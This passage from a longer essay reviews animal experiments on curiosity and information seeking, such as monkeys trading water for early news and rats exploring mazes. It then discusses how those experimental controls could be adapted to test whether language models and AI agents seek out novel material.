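An animal might only slightly prefer one option to another when neither requires it to give anything up. In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes in decisions motivated by curiosity*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) therefore measured how much of a drink monkeys would give up for early information. The monkeys chose between two gambles, each with a 50 per cent chance of a drink. The gambles differed in the size of the drink, which a bar on the screen showed, and in whether a cue would reveal the result early. The researchers varied the sizes until a monkey was indifferent between a gamble for a smaller drink with the early cue and one for a larger drink without it.

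According to Kidd and Hayden, monkeys valued learning a gamble's outcome early at about 25 per cent of the reward, so a monkey would be roughly indifferent between an informative gamble for 100 drops of water and an uninformative one for 125. That is a surprisingly large amount of water to give up for learning the outcome 2.25 seconds early. The figure also puts information and water on a common scale, which nobody had done for looking and eating in the 1950s.

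The monkeys gave up more for news of a gamble's outcome when the drink at stake was larger. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest theory of curiosity, in which an animal seeks to reduce uncertainty measured in bits, as in Berlyne's quotations experiment. A 50 per cent gamble carries one bit of uncertainty whether the prize is large or small, so by that theory the monkeys should have given up the same amount for either. They evidently also cared what the news was about.

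Some birds give up far more food for information. Pigeons choose an option that yields two food pellets on average over one that yields three if the first comes with a cue that reliably predicts the outcome. In *To know or not to know*, a review of such experiments, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) note that pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it yields a fifth as much food. Rats prefer it too, but not when they must give up a lot of food. The pigeons' willingness to give up more than rats seems more likely to reflect something other than greater curiosity, and some researchers compare them to human gamblers.

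### Information or good news?

The monkeys may have liked the cross itself rather than the information it gave. A cross on the informative colour always came before a large drink, so it could have become a secondary reinforcer, as a click does when it regularly precedes food. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledged that their experiment could not rule this out.

Secondary reinforcement alone does not predict a preference for information. Suppose a large drink is worth 1, a small one is worth 0, and a cue is worth as much as the drink it leads the monkey to expect. The informative colour produces a cue worth 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The other colour produces random shapes, which are always worth 0.5, so the two colours are equally good.

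The explanation works if good news counts for more than its share. Suppose, as an illustration, that a cue is worth the square of the expected drink. The informative colour is still worth

0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.5,

but the random colour is now worth only 0.5² = 0.25. More generally, if the chance of a large drink is p, the informative colour is worth p and the other p², so information adds

p − p² = p(1 − p).

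| Chance of a large drink | Uncertainty in bits | Value added by early news |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The two columns rise and fall together. Ajuwon and colleagues count it in favour of curiosity that monkeys want information more when the outcome is more uncertain. But a monkey that only likes good news, with a liking shaped like this one, would behave in the same way. (With a different curve, the peak would not be at 50 per cent.)

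A more telling test is whether animals seek information that can only be bad news. Pigeons apparently won't work for a cue that appears only when no food is coming, although it is as informative as a cue for food. Across species, good-news cues also influence choices more than bad-news cues. However, rats in a 2023 experiment preferred the informative option even when no distinct cue signaled food, so they had no good-news cue to attract them.

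The behaviour of monkeys after a choice also suggests curiosity. In a 2009 experiment that Kidd and Hayden describe, monkeys that had picked a safe option looked at where the risky one had been, after it was too late to change their choice. What they saw there could not signal a coming reward, because they had already given up the risky option's reward. But the risky option's location was useful to know on other trials, so the glance may have been partly a habit.

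Ajuwon and three colleagues reported in 2024 that goldfish learned what the cues meant but showed no preference for the informative option. Goldfish form associations with food, as other vertebrates do, so if such associations were enough to create the preference, the goldfish should have had it. The researchers suggested that species that prefer information have evolved a specialised mechanism for reducing uncertainty, but that is a lot to infer from one species. Goldfish may give good news no extra weight, in which case the two options are equally good for them, as in the first calculation above. The species that prefer information might then differ from goldfish only in giving good news that extra weight.

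In other explanations, the preference is a by-product of useful habits. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that starlings value early information because, in the wild, they can leave a patch and forage elsewhere once they learn it holds no food. They still value it in the laboratory, where they have nowhere else to go. This would explain why they give up food for information they cannot use. It does not explain why rats stop doing so when they would lose a lot of food, though later researchers have extended the model to cover differences between species.

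Several of these motives could operate at once, as researchers had concluded from an earlier experiment on monkeys searching for cues. In *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, two monkeys could hold their gaze on a mask to reveal a cue about a reward that their gaze could not affect. Their willingness to do this depended on both how uncertain and how likely the reward was. An animal that wanted only to reduce uncertainty would treat a 25 per cent chance of reward and a 75 per cent chance alike. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that the most convincing evidence for human-like curiosity comes mainly from rhesus macaques.

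### Brain circuits for information and novelty

Brown accepted bodily measurements as independent evidence of a drive, and researchers can now take them from single nerve cells. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 neurons in the monkeys' midbrain that probably release dopamine. Such neurons fire in a burst when a reward is better than expected. The cells that responded to water also responded to information, firing more when the informative colour appeared than when the other one did. The difference was modest. If one trial with each colour was picked at random, a typical neuron fired more for the informative colour about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference.

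This shows that the monkeys' brains handled early news much as they handled water, but not why. A cue that had become a secondary reinforcer would also excite dopamine neurons. In 2011 Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found that neurons in the lateral habenula, which respond when a monkey gets less water than it expected, also responded when information unexpectedly arrived or failed to arrive. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* reproduces those recordings, and the monkeys' choices, with a model in which the animals enjoy looking forward to a drink once they know it is coming. Recordings from the reward system therefore do not settle the dispute about good news.

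Recordings from an earlier stage of the pathway are more informative. Blanchard and colleagues found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, responded to the amount of water and to whether information was available, but did not add the two together. The brain apparently evaluates information separately before combining its value with that of water. Bussell and colleagues have since found neurons in the cortex of mice that represent the value of information, so such neurons are not unique to primates.

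*A neural network for information seeking* describes cells in the anterior cingulate cortex and the basal ganglia that become more active as the moment of finding out approaches. Monkeys waiting for news about an uncertain reward looked increasingly at the object associated with it, and when the researchers disrupted the network with drugs, the monkeys sought information less. The drug result is stronger evidence than recordings of cell activity, because it shows that the behaviour depends on the network.

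Work on novelty points to a different part of the brain. In 2021 Ahmadlou and colleagues used light to activate particular neurons in the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain, and mice then chose to interact with new objects rather than food. In 2022 Ogasawara and colleagues reported that monkeys learned to shift their gaze to make new pictures appear, although new pictures brought no more reward than familiar ones. Many neurons in the monkeys' zona incerta became active before the gaze shift, and the monkeys sought novelty less when the researchers inactivated the region. The lateral habenula and many of the dopamine neurons did not appear to control this behaviour. Seeking novelty and seeking information about a reward may therefore depend on partly separate systems, which would give some support to Berlyne's view that exploration has more than one cause.

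The mouse experiment comes close to raising an exploratory drive directly, without depriving the animal of anything. It also avoids the circularity that worried Brown, because the experimenters switched the state on instead of inferring it from the exploring. But the same stimulation made mice investigate other mice more, so the circuit may drive investigation in general. Choosing a new object over food also doesn't show whether the mouse wants to learn about the object or only to sniff and handle it.

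## Which of the controls can be run on a trained AI system?

An experimenter can run most of the controls on a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Some are easier to run on a model than on an animal, because the experimenter can start the same model afresh hundreds of times and read everything it has encountered in a session. The hardest control to run on a model is to ask nothing of it, although this was the easiest one to run on animals. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) urges researchers to borrow methods from animal research and check that their experiments rule out other explanations. Several groups have since borrowed parts of the old designs, but none of the studies described below combines enough controls to show that a model seeks out new things for their own sake.

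### How developers train a language model

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next. To write, it picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the model over an enormous amount of human writing and adjusting them a little at a time to make the word that actually came next more probable. Nobody scores the model's own writing at this stage.

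Training by reward comes later. The model writes several answers to a question, a person or a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights so that answers with better scores become more likely. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, used a method that compares each answer with the others in its group. Each answer gets an "advantage":

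A = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If one of four answers is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so the score is a reinforcer in Skinner's sense.

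Developers normally don't change a model's weights after training. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) points out that only the text in front of the model, called its context, changes during use. A model can learn a rule from its context, but it loses the rule when the session ends unless someone saves notes. Without such notes, an experimenter can repeat a test on the same model with no carryover from earlier sessions, as if Butler could have tested the same monkey 200 times on its first day in the box.

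An agent is a language model connected to tools. It writes a command, another program runs it, and the result is added to the model's context. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which a person states a goal and the agent scores 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise.

### Asking nothing of the model

A rat can be put in a maze without any words, but a language model has to start from some text, and anything in that text may act as an instruction. To withhold every goal, an experimenter would give an agent some files without a task or a score and record which ones it opens. This would count as exploration if the agent kept opening files after several neutral opening messages, not only after one that invites it to look around.

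Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, came close to this. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Every cycle began with a message that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". The agents set themselves projects in seven of the 18 runs, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. They ran experiments on themselves in four runs and wrote philosophy about their own nature in the other seven. Some models were very consistent. For example, all three GPT-5 runs produced projects, and all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs produced philosophy.

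But the same message described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. An agent that explores after reading this may be following an instruction. Szeider could have tested this by running the same models with "exploration" changed to "record-keeping", and again with no description. The agents also had little to explore, only their own notes and one person to talk to. The study shows what these models write when nobody sets them a task, but not whether they seek out unfamiliar material.

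Watching for exploration while an agent works on a task has its own problem, because agents with a task often ignore useful information they find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, left complete solutions in plain view of agents working on three sets of test tasks. On a set of command-line tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, in 97.5 per cent of runs one model saw a notice that a certain command would return the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5 per cent.

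Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity". But an agent might also leave an answer key alone because its training discouraged cheating, so a better test would be an unexplained file that has nothing to do with the task. The neglect also varied with the test conditions. When the experimenters let one model reason for longer on the command-line tasks, the share of discovered solutions it used rose from 18 to 46 per cent. Montgomery's hungry rats explored less than fed ones, so a fair test of exploration probably needs a subject with nothing else to do.

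### Letting the model choose its own goal

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, kept the task but let the subject choose the goal. They compared 50 runs of each of five models with 175 people who had played a computer game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions, chose two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the flask had filled. A surprise test on the recipes followed. Because the people didn't expect the test and weren't paid to learn recipes, any effort they made to learn all six was largely their own choice.

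The table gives averages. The last column measures how evenly a player spread its choices over the six potions. It is 0 for a player that always chose the same potion and 1.79 for one that chose all six equally often.

| Player | Correct brews | Score on the surprise test | Chose the same potion as last time | Variety of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
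| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

(Centaur is a model that its developers trained further on the results of psychology experiments.)

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it over and over. Its median score on the surprise test was 17 per cent, the score of a player who knew one recipe out of six. Gemini 2.5 Pro varied its choices nearly as much as people did and learned almost every recipe. Molinaro and colleagues also let a newer model, GPT-5.4, play on a website like the one people had used. It chose the same potion as last time on 84 per cent of turns, often whether or not the recipe had worked.

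The game is weak evidence that Gemini is curious and GPT-5 is not, because the opening text described a game in which players create potions, and each success produced a message that the flask had filled. A model that brews one potion 140 times is doing what the text describes. The people had similar instructions and still tried most of the potions, perhaps out of interest or because students in an experiment expect a test. The game would be a better test of exploration if it listed the potions without asking anyone to brew them.

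### The same files with nothing to solve

Harlow's control monkeys had the puzzle's parts but nothing to solve. An experimenter could set up a similar comparison for an AI agent by putting a coded letter in a folder with a key split over three files. The key would fit the letter in half the sessions and belong to a different letter in the rest. Both versions of the folder would hold the same number of files and words, and the agent would not be asked to do anything with either.

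Later in the same session, the experimenter would put a second letter, with a working key, into both folders and record whether the agent starts work on it and how many errors it makes. This would be a better measure than time spent on the first letter, since an agent may spend longest on a puzzle it can't solve. If agents that had a working key the first time make fewer errors, they have learned the method without being asked to. The record of the earlier work has to stay in the context, because otherwise the agent couldn't use what it learned.

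If agents take up the second letter more often after solving the first, that suggests solving it was rewarding. The evidence is weak, because a coded letter with a key beside it is close to a request to decode it. The experimenter could offer the second letter alongside an equally long text that needs no solving, and see which the agent opens.

### A rule learned for access alone

Questions are the easiest sign of curiosity to count in a chatbot. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) sorts the questions that models ask people into those that express curiosity and other kinds. It measures curiosity as it appears in conversation. As evidence of a motive, a count of questions has the same weakness as a count of an animal's looks through a single door. A chatbot may ask a question because its training favoured keeping the conversation going.

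Butler solved this problem with two doors and an arbitrary colour rule. An equivalent test for an agent would use two commands with meaningless names, one that returns a passage the agent has not read and one that returns a passage it has. At first the agent can't know which is which, so it should use each about half the time. If new text is rewarding, the agent should come to favour the command that provides it, and should switch after the experimenter secretly swaps the two, as Montgomery's rats did when he moved the maze.

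The names matter because a model is trained on text that uses ordinary words in many settings. Molinaro and colleagues ran a version of their game in which invented words such as "dax" and "blicket" replaced the potions and ingredients. GPT-5 still repeated its last choice 99 per cent of the time, so its repetition did not depend on the story about potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate was 7 per cent with potions, 17 per cent with invented words and 45 per cent in another version that used acrobatic moves. The underlying rules were the same each time, so a result from a single version could have been badly misleading about this model.

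The order of the options also matters. In all 50 runs of the potion game, Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite potion was the first on the list. If the first option had also been the new one, this habit would have looked like a strong preference for novelty. Molinaro and colleagues could recognise it because they had used ten versions of the game with the potions in different places. They also gave the models a fishing game in which the order of the options changed on every turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not succeed there by always choosing the same position, but it still changed its goal in only 10 of 40 runs.

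### Knowing beforehand what is new

Nobody can list everything a large model read in training, so an old text may be familiar to it without the experimenter knowing. Experimenters can avoid this by writing the material after training has ended, preferably with a program that combines names, places and events at random. They can then make each passage familiar in half the sessions and new in the other half, which addresses Brown's worry about wooden blocks that look like food.

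With a language model, unlike with a rat, an experimenter can also calculate in advance how surprising a stimulus will be, because the model gives a probability for every word in a passage. A word with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and a word with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits.

Surprise alone is a bad measure of what there is to learn, though, because random noise is always surprising. Researchers call this the "noisy TV problem", after the idea that an agent rewarded for surprise would sit in front of a television showing static. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that

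average surprise = information about the hidden rule + noise that remains once the rule is known.

Suppose someone tosses a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The first toss gives 1 bit of surprise, all of which is information about the coin, and later tosses give no surprise or information. If the coin is instead known to be fair, every toss gives 1 bit of surprise but no information about the coin.

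Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether a model's own predictions could provide a better reward for exploring. For each of three small artificial worlds, they trained a model to predict what would happen next, then trained a second program to explore and rewarded it according to the first model's predictions. In one world, the explorer chose points at which to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisy in some squares of a checkerboard pattern. The others were the code-breaking game Mastermind and a game about discovering how potions transform stones.

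The experimenters compared several rewards, including surprise and one they devised, which measured how much seeing the present observation improved the model's predictions of later ones. Explorers rewarded for surprise did well at Mastermind when the feedback was reliable. When the experimenters made some of the feedback random, these explorers did worse than a program that guessed at random, and in the checkerboard world they went to the noisy squares. Explorers rewarded for better predictions avoided the noise and did about as well there as ones rewarded directly for success.

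These experiments show how to measure novelty before a choice, but they don't show that a language model is curious, since the explorers sought information because the experimenters rewarded them for it. An experimenter could score each passage by how much reading it improves the model's predictions of related passages. The model could then choose between a real passage and one of shuffled words that is equally hard to predict but doesn't improve those predictions. If the model prefers the real passage, it is not just choosing whatever is hardest to predict.

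Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that in worlds where each action changes the situation for the next one, no reward calculated from a finite set of the model's predictions always equals the information gained. This is less of a problem when each observation depends only on the current action and a hidden rule. A collection of passages roughly meets this condition if opening one doesn't change any of them.

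### Equal length and equal freedom

Montgomery's large maze offered rats more room as well as more to inspect. For a model, the equivalent of extra room is extra text or extra things to do. Because the length of a passage could also affect the choice, the novel and familiar options should return the same number of words. They should also leave the model with the same commands. If opening a new folder gives the model a search tool, it may open the folder to get the tool rather than to see something new.

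Engländer and colleagues found that the tools available to an agent affect what it investigates. When they added a file editor to a plain command line, the agents solved more programming tasks but became less likely to examine a solution they had found. This happened in every comparison. For one of the models, the likelihood fell by 14 to 48 per cent of its earlier value, although its latest round of training had not included the editor.

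As in Chapman and Levy's experiment with rats, the test is whether the system still prefers the new option when the alternative offers as much room.

### Two hundred choices

An experimenter could combine these controls in one test modelled on Butler's box. At the start of each session, the model reads a 300-word passage that a program wrote that day. It then gets two commands, named with randomly drawn invented words and listed in random order. One command always returns the same passage, and the other returns, each time, a 300-word passage that the model has not read. The model tries each command once to learn what it does. It then has one more turn, with no task and no score, in which it may use either command. The experimenter records the choice and ends the session.

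A model with no preference will choose the unread passage half the time. Over 200 sessions, that gives an average of

200 × 0.5 = 100 choices,

with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.

| Choices of the unread passage | Standard deviations above 100 | Probability of at least this many by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.4 | 9 in 100 |
| 115 | 2.1 | 2 in 100 |
| 120 | 2.8 | 3 in 1,000 |
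| 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |

130 choices would show a preference. A bias toward one of the words, or toward the first place on the list, could not produce that result, because the experimenter shuffled both. A model that always takes the first option would score about 100.

A weak preference would be easy to miss with too few sessions. If the model chose the unread passage 55 per cent of the time, it would do so in 110 of 200 sessions on average, a result that luck alone often produces. In 900 sessions the average would be 495, which is three standard deviations above the 450 expected by chance. Nobody could use a new monkey for each of 900 sessions, but running that many separate sessions with a model is fairly easy.

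The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent. Developers can set a model to pick the most probable word every time, and identical sessions would then produce nearly identical answers. Two hundred of them would provide little more evidence than one. The passages, labels and positions therefore have to vary from session to session. The result would also apply only to the model tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 played the potion game so differently that it would be rash to generalise to other models.

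A count of 130 would not show a drive, because this test measures one response in one condition. To avoid the circularity that Brown described, an experimenter would have to change something beforehand and predict the effect. For example, the model could read the familiar passage once in some sessions and five times in others. A count that rose with the number of readings would resemble the curve Butler found when he varied how long monkeys had gone without a view. (Whether a model can go without anything in the way a monkey does is another matter.)

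Stimulus satiation could explain even a rising count, because the model might only be avoiding repetition. A third command that returns 300 words of filler would help separate the explanations, because a model that only avoids repetition should choose filler as readily as a new passage.

The preference could also come from the text and rewards the model was trained on, or from an expectation that someone will ask about the passage later. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka dealt with a similar problem in monkeys by making the information arrive whichever option the monkey chose. In a test of a model, both commands could lead to the same new passage, one immediately and the other after a delay, with any questions coming only after the delay. If the model still chose to see the passage immediately, needing it to answer a question would not explain the choice.

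### Does a curious system have to keep what it learns?

Amayuelas and colleagues would ask for more than a preference. Their paper argues for a position and reports no experiments, but it proposes tests for four requirements that it draws from earlier work on artificial curiosity. For each of them, the experimenter compares what the agent does with what it should do:

- The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action, and the experimenter checks the prediction against what happens.
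- Its predictions improve with what it observes, more than those of a control agent that doesn't receive the observations.
- It chooses the more informative of two actions that are equally useful for its task, and stops doing so when the experimenter disables whatever signals the expected gain.
- It keeps the improvement after the experimenter clears its context but leaves its saved notes, and loses it if the notes go too.

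Fifth, open-ended curiosity requires that the system find its own questions. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents explore only "stochastically", varying their output by chance without improving a model of the world.

The main objection is that a language model's predictions do improve as its context fills up. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the requirements about predicting and improving. They reply that the agent's actions still follow its task, not the expected gain in knowledge, and that the improvement is lost when the context is. The design with 200 sessions tests the first part of this reply by removing the task and checking whether the model still picks the more informative option. It could not settle the question, because the experimenter has not identified a signal to disable.

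Requiring a system to keep the improvement seems too strict as a condition for curiosity. A rat that forgot a maze overnight would still have explored it the day before. Retention matters more for whether exploring benefits a system.

### Adding a reward and taking it away

Deci's puzzle experiment can't be copied by running 200 sessions without a reward, then 200 with points for opening new passages, then 200 more without points. The last set starts from the same weights and the same empty context as the first, so the two can differ only by chance.

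Some record of the reward has to remain after it ends, so an experimenter could offer points on turns 21 to 40 of one long session and withdraw them on turn 41. A second set of sessions would never mention points. If the model then chose new passages less often in the first set than in the second, the reward would have had the effect that Deci reported in people. The model might also choose them less often because it took the withdrawal as a sign that nobody wants the passages opened any more. To check for this, the experimenter could give an unrelated reason for ending the points.

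The alternative is to change the weights, as Xiong and colleagues did. They compared models that received scores throughout training with models that first went through a phase of "unrewarded exploration", and concluded that language models show latent learning, as Blodgett's and Tolman's rats did. The table gives each model's best average result across six mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Model | Before | After the "unrewarded" phase | Scores throughout | "Unrewarded" phase, then scores |
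|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

In the "unrewarded" phase, Xiong and colleagues skipped the scoring and gave every answer an advantage of 1. The training therefore still aimed to reinforce every response, right or wrong, as if a rat found food in every alley of a maze, including the blind ones. It pushed the model towards whatever it had just written, within limits on how far the model could change.

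A model can improve under such training without discovering anything new. If its usual answers are right more often than its rare ones, strengthening its habits will raise its score. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that the phase should not make a model worse on average, but it assumes that the model already favours the better words, compared with the reference version that training keeps it close to. Their formula also divides each answer's influence by its length, which may favour short answers. A model that had been losing marks by rambling could gain some just by stopping sooner.

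The results also differ from Blodgett's. His unfed rats hardly improved until they found food, whereas these models improved by 2.4 to 12.9 points before they received any scores. Their final lead over the models that had scores throughout was only 0.4 to 3.1 points. If each phase ran for the full 500 steps that Xiong and colleagues list, the models with both phases also had twice as much training.

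Some of the gains come from very few questions. Results on one of the six tests move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that the test has 40 questions. The Qwen 1.5B model answered five more of them correctly after the "unrewarded" phase, which accounts for 2.1 of the 2.4 points it gained on average across the six tests.

One result comes closer to latent learning. After the "unrewarded" phase, a 7B Qwen model that can process images fell from 78.4 to 77.3 per cent on a test of finding the right place to click on a screen. After a further phase with scores, it reached 85.5 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent for the version trained with scores throughout. The extra training could also explain the higher result.

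A closer copy of Blodgett's experiment would not change the weights. An agent would move through a set of folders with no task, and the experimenter would then ask it to find a particular file. A control agent would spend as long in a different set of folders before getting the same request. If the first agent made far fewer wrong turns from the start, it would have learned the layout without a reward and used that knowledge only once it had a task. As with Blodgett's rats, this would not show why the agent had explored.

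## Which of the inferences depended on the subjects being animals?

The inferences about motive depended on the subjects being animals far more than the inferences about learning did. If an experimenter moves a reward to the other arm of a maze and the subject follows it, the subject has learned where the reward is, whether it is a rat or a computer program. But when psychologists explained why their animals had learned, they relied on facts that seemed too obvious to state. A rat's body can run short of what it needs. Its life has been short and simple enough that the experimenter knows roughly what has rewarded it. It has never read anything about curiosity, it is distantly related to the experimenter, and it remains the same animal from one day to the next.

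### Going without

Withholding food or water increased a need that experimenters could measure separately from the animal's behaviour. Young and Brown describe a clear example from Curt Richter's work on salt. Rats without adrenal glands lose salt in their urine and die within 10 to 15 days. When Richter let such rats drink a 3 per cent salt solution, they took in several times the normal amount and survived in apparently good health. The salt loss, extra drinking and survival are separate observations, so it is not circular to conclude that the rats drank because they needed salt.

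Nobody ever had evidence of a bodily deficit behind exploration. Butler knew only how many hours his monkeys had gone without a view, but those hours did affect them. A language model computes nothing between messages, so leaving it alone for eight hours has the same effect as leaving it alone for a second. The experimenter has to change the text instead. Repeating a passage is a poor substitute for deprivation. A model that has learned from human writing may move on after five copies simply because writers do.

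Another possibility is to build a need into the system. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) distinguishes between agents whose desires come from the wording of a prompt and agents whose deficits persist whatever the prompt contains. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, describe a simulated agent of the second kind, which is not a language model. It has three competing needs and "survives" only if it finds resources in a virtual world. An experimenter could deplete one of its stores, as Siegel did by depriving his rats of water, and predict what the agent will look for.

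However, this agent seeks information mainly to work out how to meet its three needs, so it illustrates Hull's theory well but is a poor test of whether anything explores without a need. A programmer could add a fourth store that only new information refills, but the agent would then explore because the programmer had made exploring necessary. That would not replace discovering that a subject suffers from a lack nobody designed.

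### The same subject the next day

Berlyne's inference that a rat's interest in a place recovers a little less each day depended on the rat remembering the place and living through the days in between. A language model without saved notes neither remembers earlier sessions nor lives through the time between them. Within a session, it may become less likely to open the same passage again, but in a new session its interest will be back at full strength. It would be a mistake to call this recovery, because the model is in the same state as when it first met the passage.

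An agent that saves notes and reads them later is a closer match. If its notes became shorter or vaguer with time, its interest in an old folder might partly revive, as a rat's does. But the curve would then depend on how someone had set up the notes, whereas the rate at which a rat forgets is a property of the animal.

It is also unclear whether an AI system has a lasting subject. The philosophy paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025) places language agents close to adult humans in the complexity of their behaviour, but doubts that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent. A preference for whatever comes first on a list, like Claude Sonnet 4.5's in the potion game, is weak evidence of a desire.

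### What had rewarded the subject before?

Harlow's monkeys had a fairly short history of reward, and the laboratory had supplied most of it. Secondary reinforcement was also a weak explanation for their persistence, since its effect should have faded without food.

For a model trained by reward, past reward is a much stronger rival explanation, partly because the training may have rewarded exploration itself. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts to repair a program, scoring 1 for a working repair and 0 otherwise. In half of the attempts, it happens to open an unfamiliar file first, which often helps. The average score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each success has a normalized advantage of 1.22 and each failure has one of −0.82.

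| | Attempts | Successes | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened an unfamiliar file | 50 | 30 | +0.41 |
| Did not | 50 | 10 | −0.41 |

This training method makes every action in a successful attempt more likely. The score depends only on the repair, but on average the training also strengthens the agent's tendency to open unfamiliar files. After thousands of such tasks, the agent may open new files wherever it finds them. An observer who gave it a folder and no task would then see behavior very like curiosity.

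Persistence without reward was the best evidence that the monkeys' exploration didn't come from past rewards. It is no evidence either way in a model whose weights no longer change, because a habit left by training can't fade through lack of reward. The model may open new files in its ten-thousandth unrewarded session as readily as in its first.

Learning an arbitrary rule is also weaker evidence in a model than in an animal. Reward training covers many kinds of tasks and may teach a general strategy, such as trying each command and then using whichever one brings in new material. A model with that strategy would pass Butler's two-door test even if it had never seen the command names before. The same explanation is less plausible for Butler's monkeys, because food rewards would have had to teach them an equally general strategy, and they had been trained on far fewer tasks.

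Researchers on animal minds often treat learned association as the explanation they must rule out first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, critics object that a simple explanation shouldn't be preferred automatically, and that anyone who prefers it should give a reason, such as independent evidence. Language models provide such a reason because developers do train them by reward, so researchers don't have to guess at an unrecorded one, such as an animal's past meal.

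The best substitute for a known history is to compare copies of the same model, which no one could do with monkeys. Developers can keep a copy from before reward training and give it and the later copy the same choice between read and unread passages. If only the later copy prefers unread passages, reward training probably produced the preference. A better test would be to train two copies of the early model, one on tasks in which looking at extra files helps and the other on tasks in which it wastes time. This would be like rearing some rats on liquid food to test Brown's suspicion about wooden blocks.

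The comparison could lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that an early copy, which has only learned to continue text, has no preference. The copy may ignore the commands because it doesn't treat them as something to use. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026) warns against this kind of mistake, in which some incidental feature of a test hides an ability. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* describes the same kind of mistake with dogs. Researchers in early studies concluded that dogs can't keep track of a hidden reward, but the dogs had been following the container that carried it. The early copy would therefore need a test it can take by continuing text, such as a document in which either passage could come next.

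### How early is early?

According to Nagel, Berlyne also argued that play and exploration appear too early in life for an animal to have learned them by satisfying its other needs. The argument is suggestive at best for infant monkeys, because they nurse from birth and may have been rewarded with food before they began to explore. Developers could test it much more cleanly in a model, because they can save copies throughout training and examine one from before the first reward.

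But a model that has received no rewards differs from a newborn because its developers have already trained it on an enormous amount of human writing. A much earlier copy would have been trained on almost no text, but it would also be unable to use a command, so no test would reveal a preference. Monkeys develop the ability to push a door with little help from descriptions of doing so, whereas a language model's training supplies both the skill a test requires and the text that might explain the result.

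One could also argue that reward training corresponds to the monkey's evolution rather than its lifetime. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, follows Skinner in treating reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error through which natural selection works. On this view, a trained preference belongs to the model the way a liking for sweetness belongs to a rat. The comparison has some merit, because the preference is present at the start of every session and doesn't wear off between them.

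Even so, the result would not mean what it did in the 1950s. Montgomery's rats were evidence against Hull's theory because they learned something new when no obvious need was reduced. If a model explores because its training rewarded answers that involved exploring, its behavior is what theories of reward predict.

### Relatives and strangers

Extending the word "curiosity" from people to monkeys seemed reasonable partly because the two are related. Biologists call a trait homologous when two species inherited it from a common ancestor. Tool use, for example, may be homologous in people and chimpanzees, whose common ancestor lived 6 to 8 million years ago. Harlow's monkeys are more distantly related to us, but when a monkey and a child both pull at a latch, their similar brains are still plausibly doing similar things.

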